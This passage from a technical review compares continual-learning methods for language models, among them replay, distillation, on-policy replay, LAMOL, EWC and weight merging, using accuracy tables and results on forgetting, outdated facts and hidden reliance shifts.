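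Their own method, on-policy replay, keeps old prompts but not the old answers. After each task the current model answers the stored prompts, and the answers that score best become the replay data for the next task. The stored part is real and the answers are generated, so it sits between experience replay and generative replay. These are the scores on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Reported final accuracy | Mean of the eight task scores | Backward transfer, in points | Score on meeting summaries |
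|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 55.0 | 57.7 | −13.9 | 59.2 |
| Replay | 62.6 | 65.5 | −4.3 | 59.7 |
| Distillation | 61.2 | 61.2 | −1.0 | 27.8 |
| On-policy replay | 65.5 | 66.1 | −2.3 | 63.8 |

The first two columns of scores should agree, because Chen and colleagues define final accuracy as the mean over the tasks, but they differ by up to three points. On-policy replay leads plain replay by 2.9 points in the reported figures but by only 0.6 in the recalculated ones. When both methods could replay 10% of the old data, they were about level, with plain replay at 66.1 and on-policy replay at 65.9.

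Distillation forgot least but did badly on meeting summaries, and the same happened on the other two models. Its derived learning accuracy is about 62, against 66 to 70 for the other methods, whichever average one uses. Summarising requires a large change in how the model writes, but the penalty keeps the model close to its old behaviour. The resulting loss of plasticity is visible in this sequence but not in the biomedical tasks, whose answers are short labels.

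Distillation did worse still when the model had to choose among all the classes it had seen. Kim and Choi tested it on four such benchmarks with two small models. It ended below plain fine-tuning in seven of the eight cases and level with it in the other. LAMOL beat fine-tuning in seven. On the benchmark with 77 kinds of banking query, Llama-3.2-1B ended at 24.9% after fine-tuning, 20.9% with distillation and 64.3% with LAMOL. The baseline with frozen layers beat both methods, at 80.3%. This matches the results on images, where class-incremental learning needed examples of old classes or a fixed representation of them.

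Replay can also use distillation if the old model supplies the targets on old prompts. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following in turn, with a separate expert model teaching each skill. Averaged over 14 tests, the model scored 6.2 points lower when it learned from the experts one after another than when it learned from all of them together. Replay closed 3.8 points of that gap when the old skills shared a fixed amount of replay, and 5.8 points when each old skill got seven training steps at every later stage. The larger replay share lowered the score on the newest skill.

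Replaying each old skill for seven steps per stage takes 70 steps over five stages, because the last four stages replay one, two, three and four old skills. Ten stages would take 315 steps. An alternative that stores a copy of the model after every stage and learns from all the copies at the end closed 5.9 points of the gap, about the same as replay, but it needs storage for every copy.

Qiu also tried merging the five experts' weights directly, without further training. Keeping all the experts and merging them at the end worked better than merging them one stage at a time, and beat every trained version by more than three points. The experts had all started from the same model and moved only slightly away from it, which Qiu calls the most favourable case for merging. Merging one stage at a time left a model that gave safe answers to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

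### One hundred tasks without stored data

In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to memorise 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, with no stored examples. They tried generative replay, distillation on new inputs, and either online EWC or synaptic intelligence, alone and together. They also compared sharing one LoRA module across all tasks with merging each task's update into the main weights and starting a new module for the next task.

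After 100 tasks, the model answered 1.2% of all questions correctly with plain fine-tuning and 8.1% with the best single method. Combining all three kinds of protection with the merged modules raised this to 34.9%. Replay and merging gave the largest gains, and their combined gain exceeded the sum of their separate gains. Merging probably helps because a shared module has to fit all 100 tasks into one low-rank update, whereas the sum of 100 separate updates can have up to 100 times the rank.

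Even with the best combination, the model forgot most of what it was meant to remember. The tests also reused the training questions, so they measure memorisation and give little evidence about skills that must work on new examples.

### When the old answer is wrong

All these comparisons treat a change in an old answer as a loss. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) added a test in which some old answers had become false. It updated Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, with 500 changed facts at each step. A separate set of unchanged facts showed whether the update damaged other knowledge.

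Distillation from the previous model did poorly at replacing the outdated facts. But on three unrelated tasks learned in sequence, it was the only one of eight methods to finish at or above the model's original score on all three. Distillation limits how much the model changes, which preserved both the old skills and the outdated facts. Replay also preserves outdated facts if the buffer still holds the old answers, but someone can find and delete those examples. EWC stores only a number for each weight, so an outdated fact has no single entry to delete.

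A model can also keep answering correctly while changing which parts of the input it relies on. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, tested for this by blocking parts of the input, such as the image or the text within it. Distillation cut the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 2.72% to 1.57%, but in 66.3% of the comparisons the model kept most of its accuracy while changing what it relied on, compared with 14.4% under plain sequential training. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, which counts a change as hidden only if accuracy barely falls, and distillation makes that more common. The result is still a reason to check more than final accuracy when a model reads charts or scanned documents, since a model that guesses correctly on one document may fail on the next.
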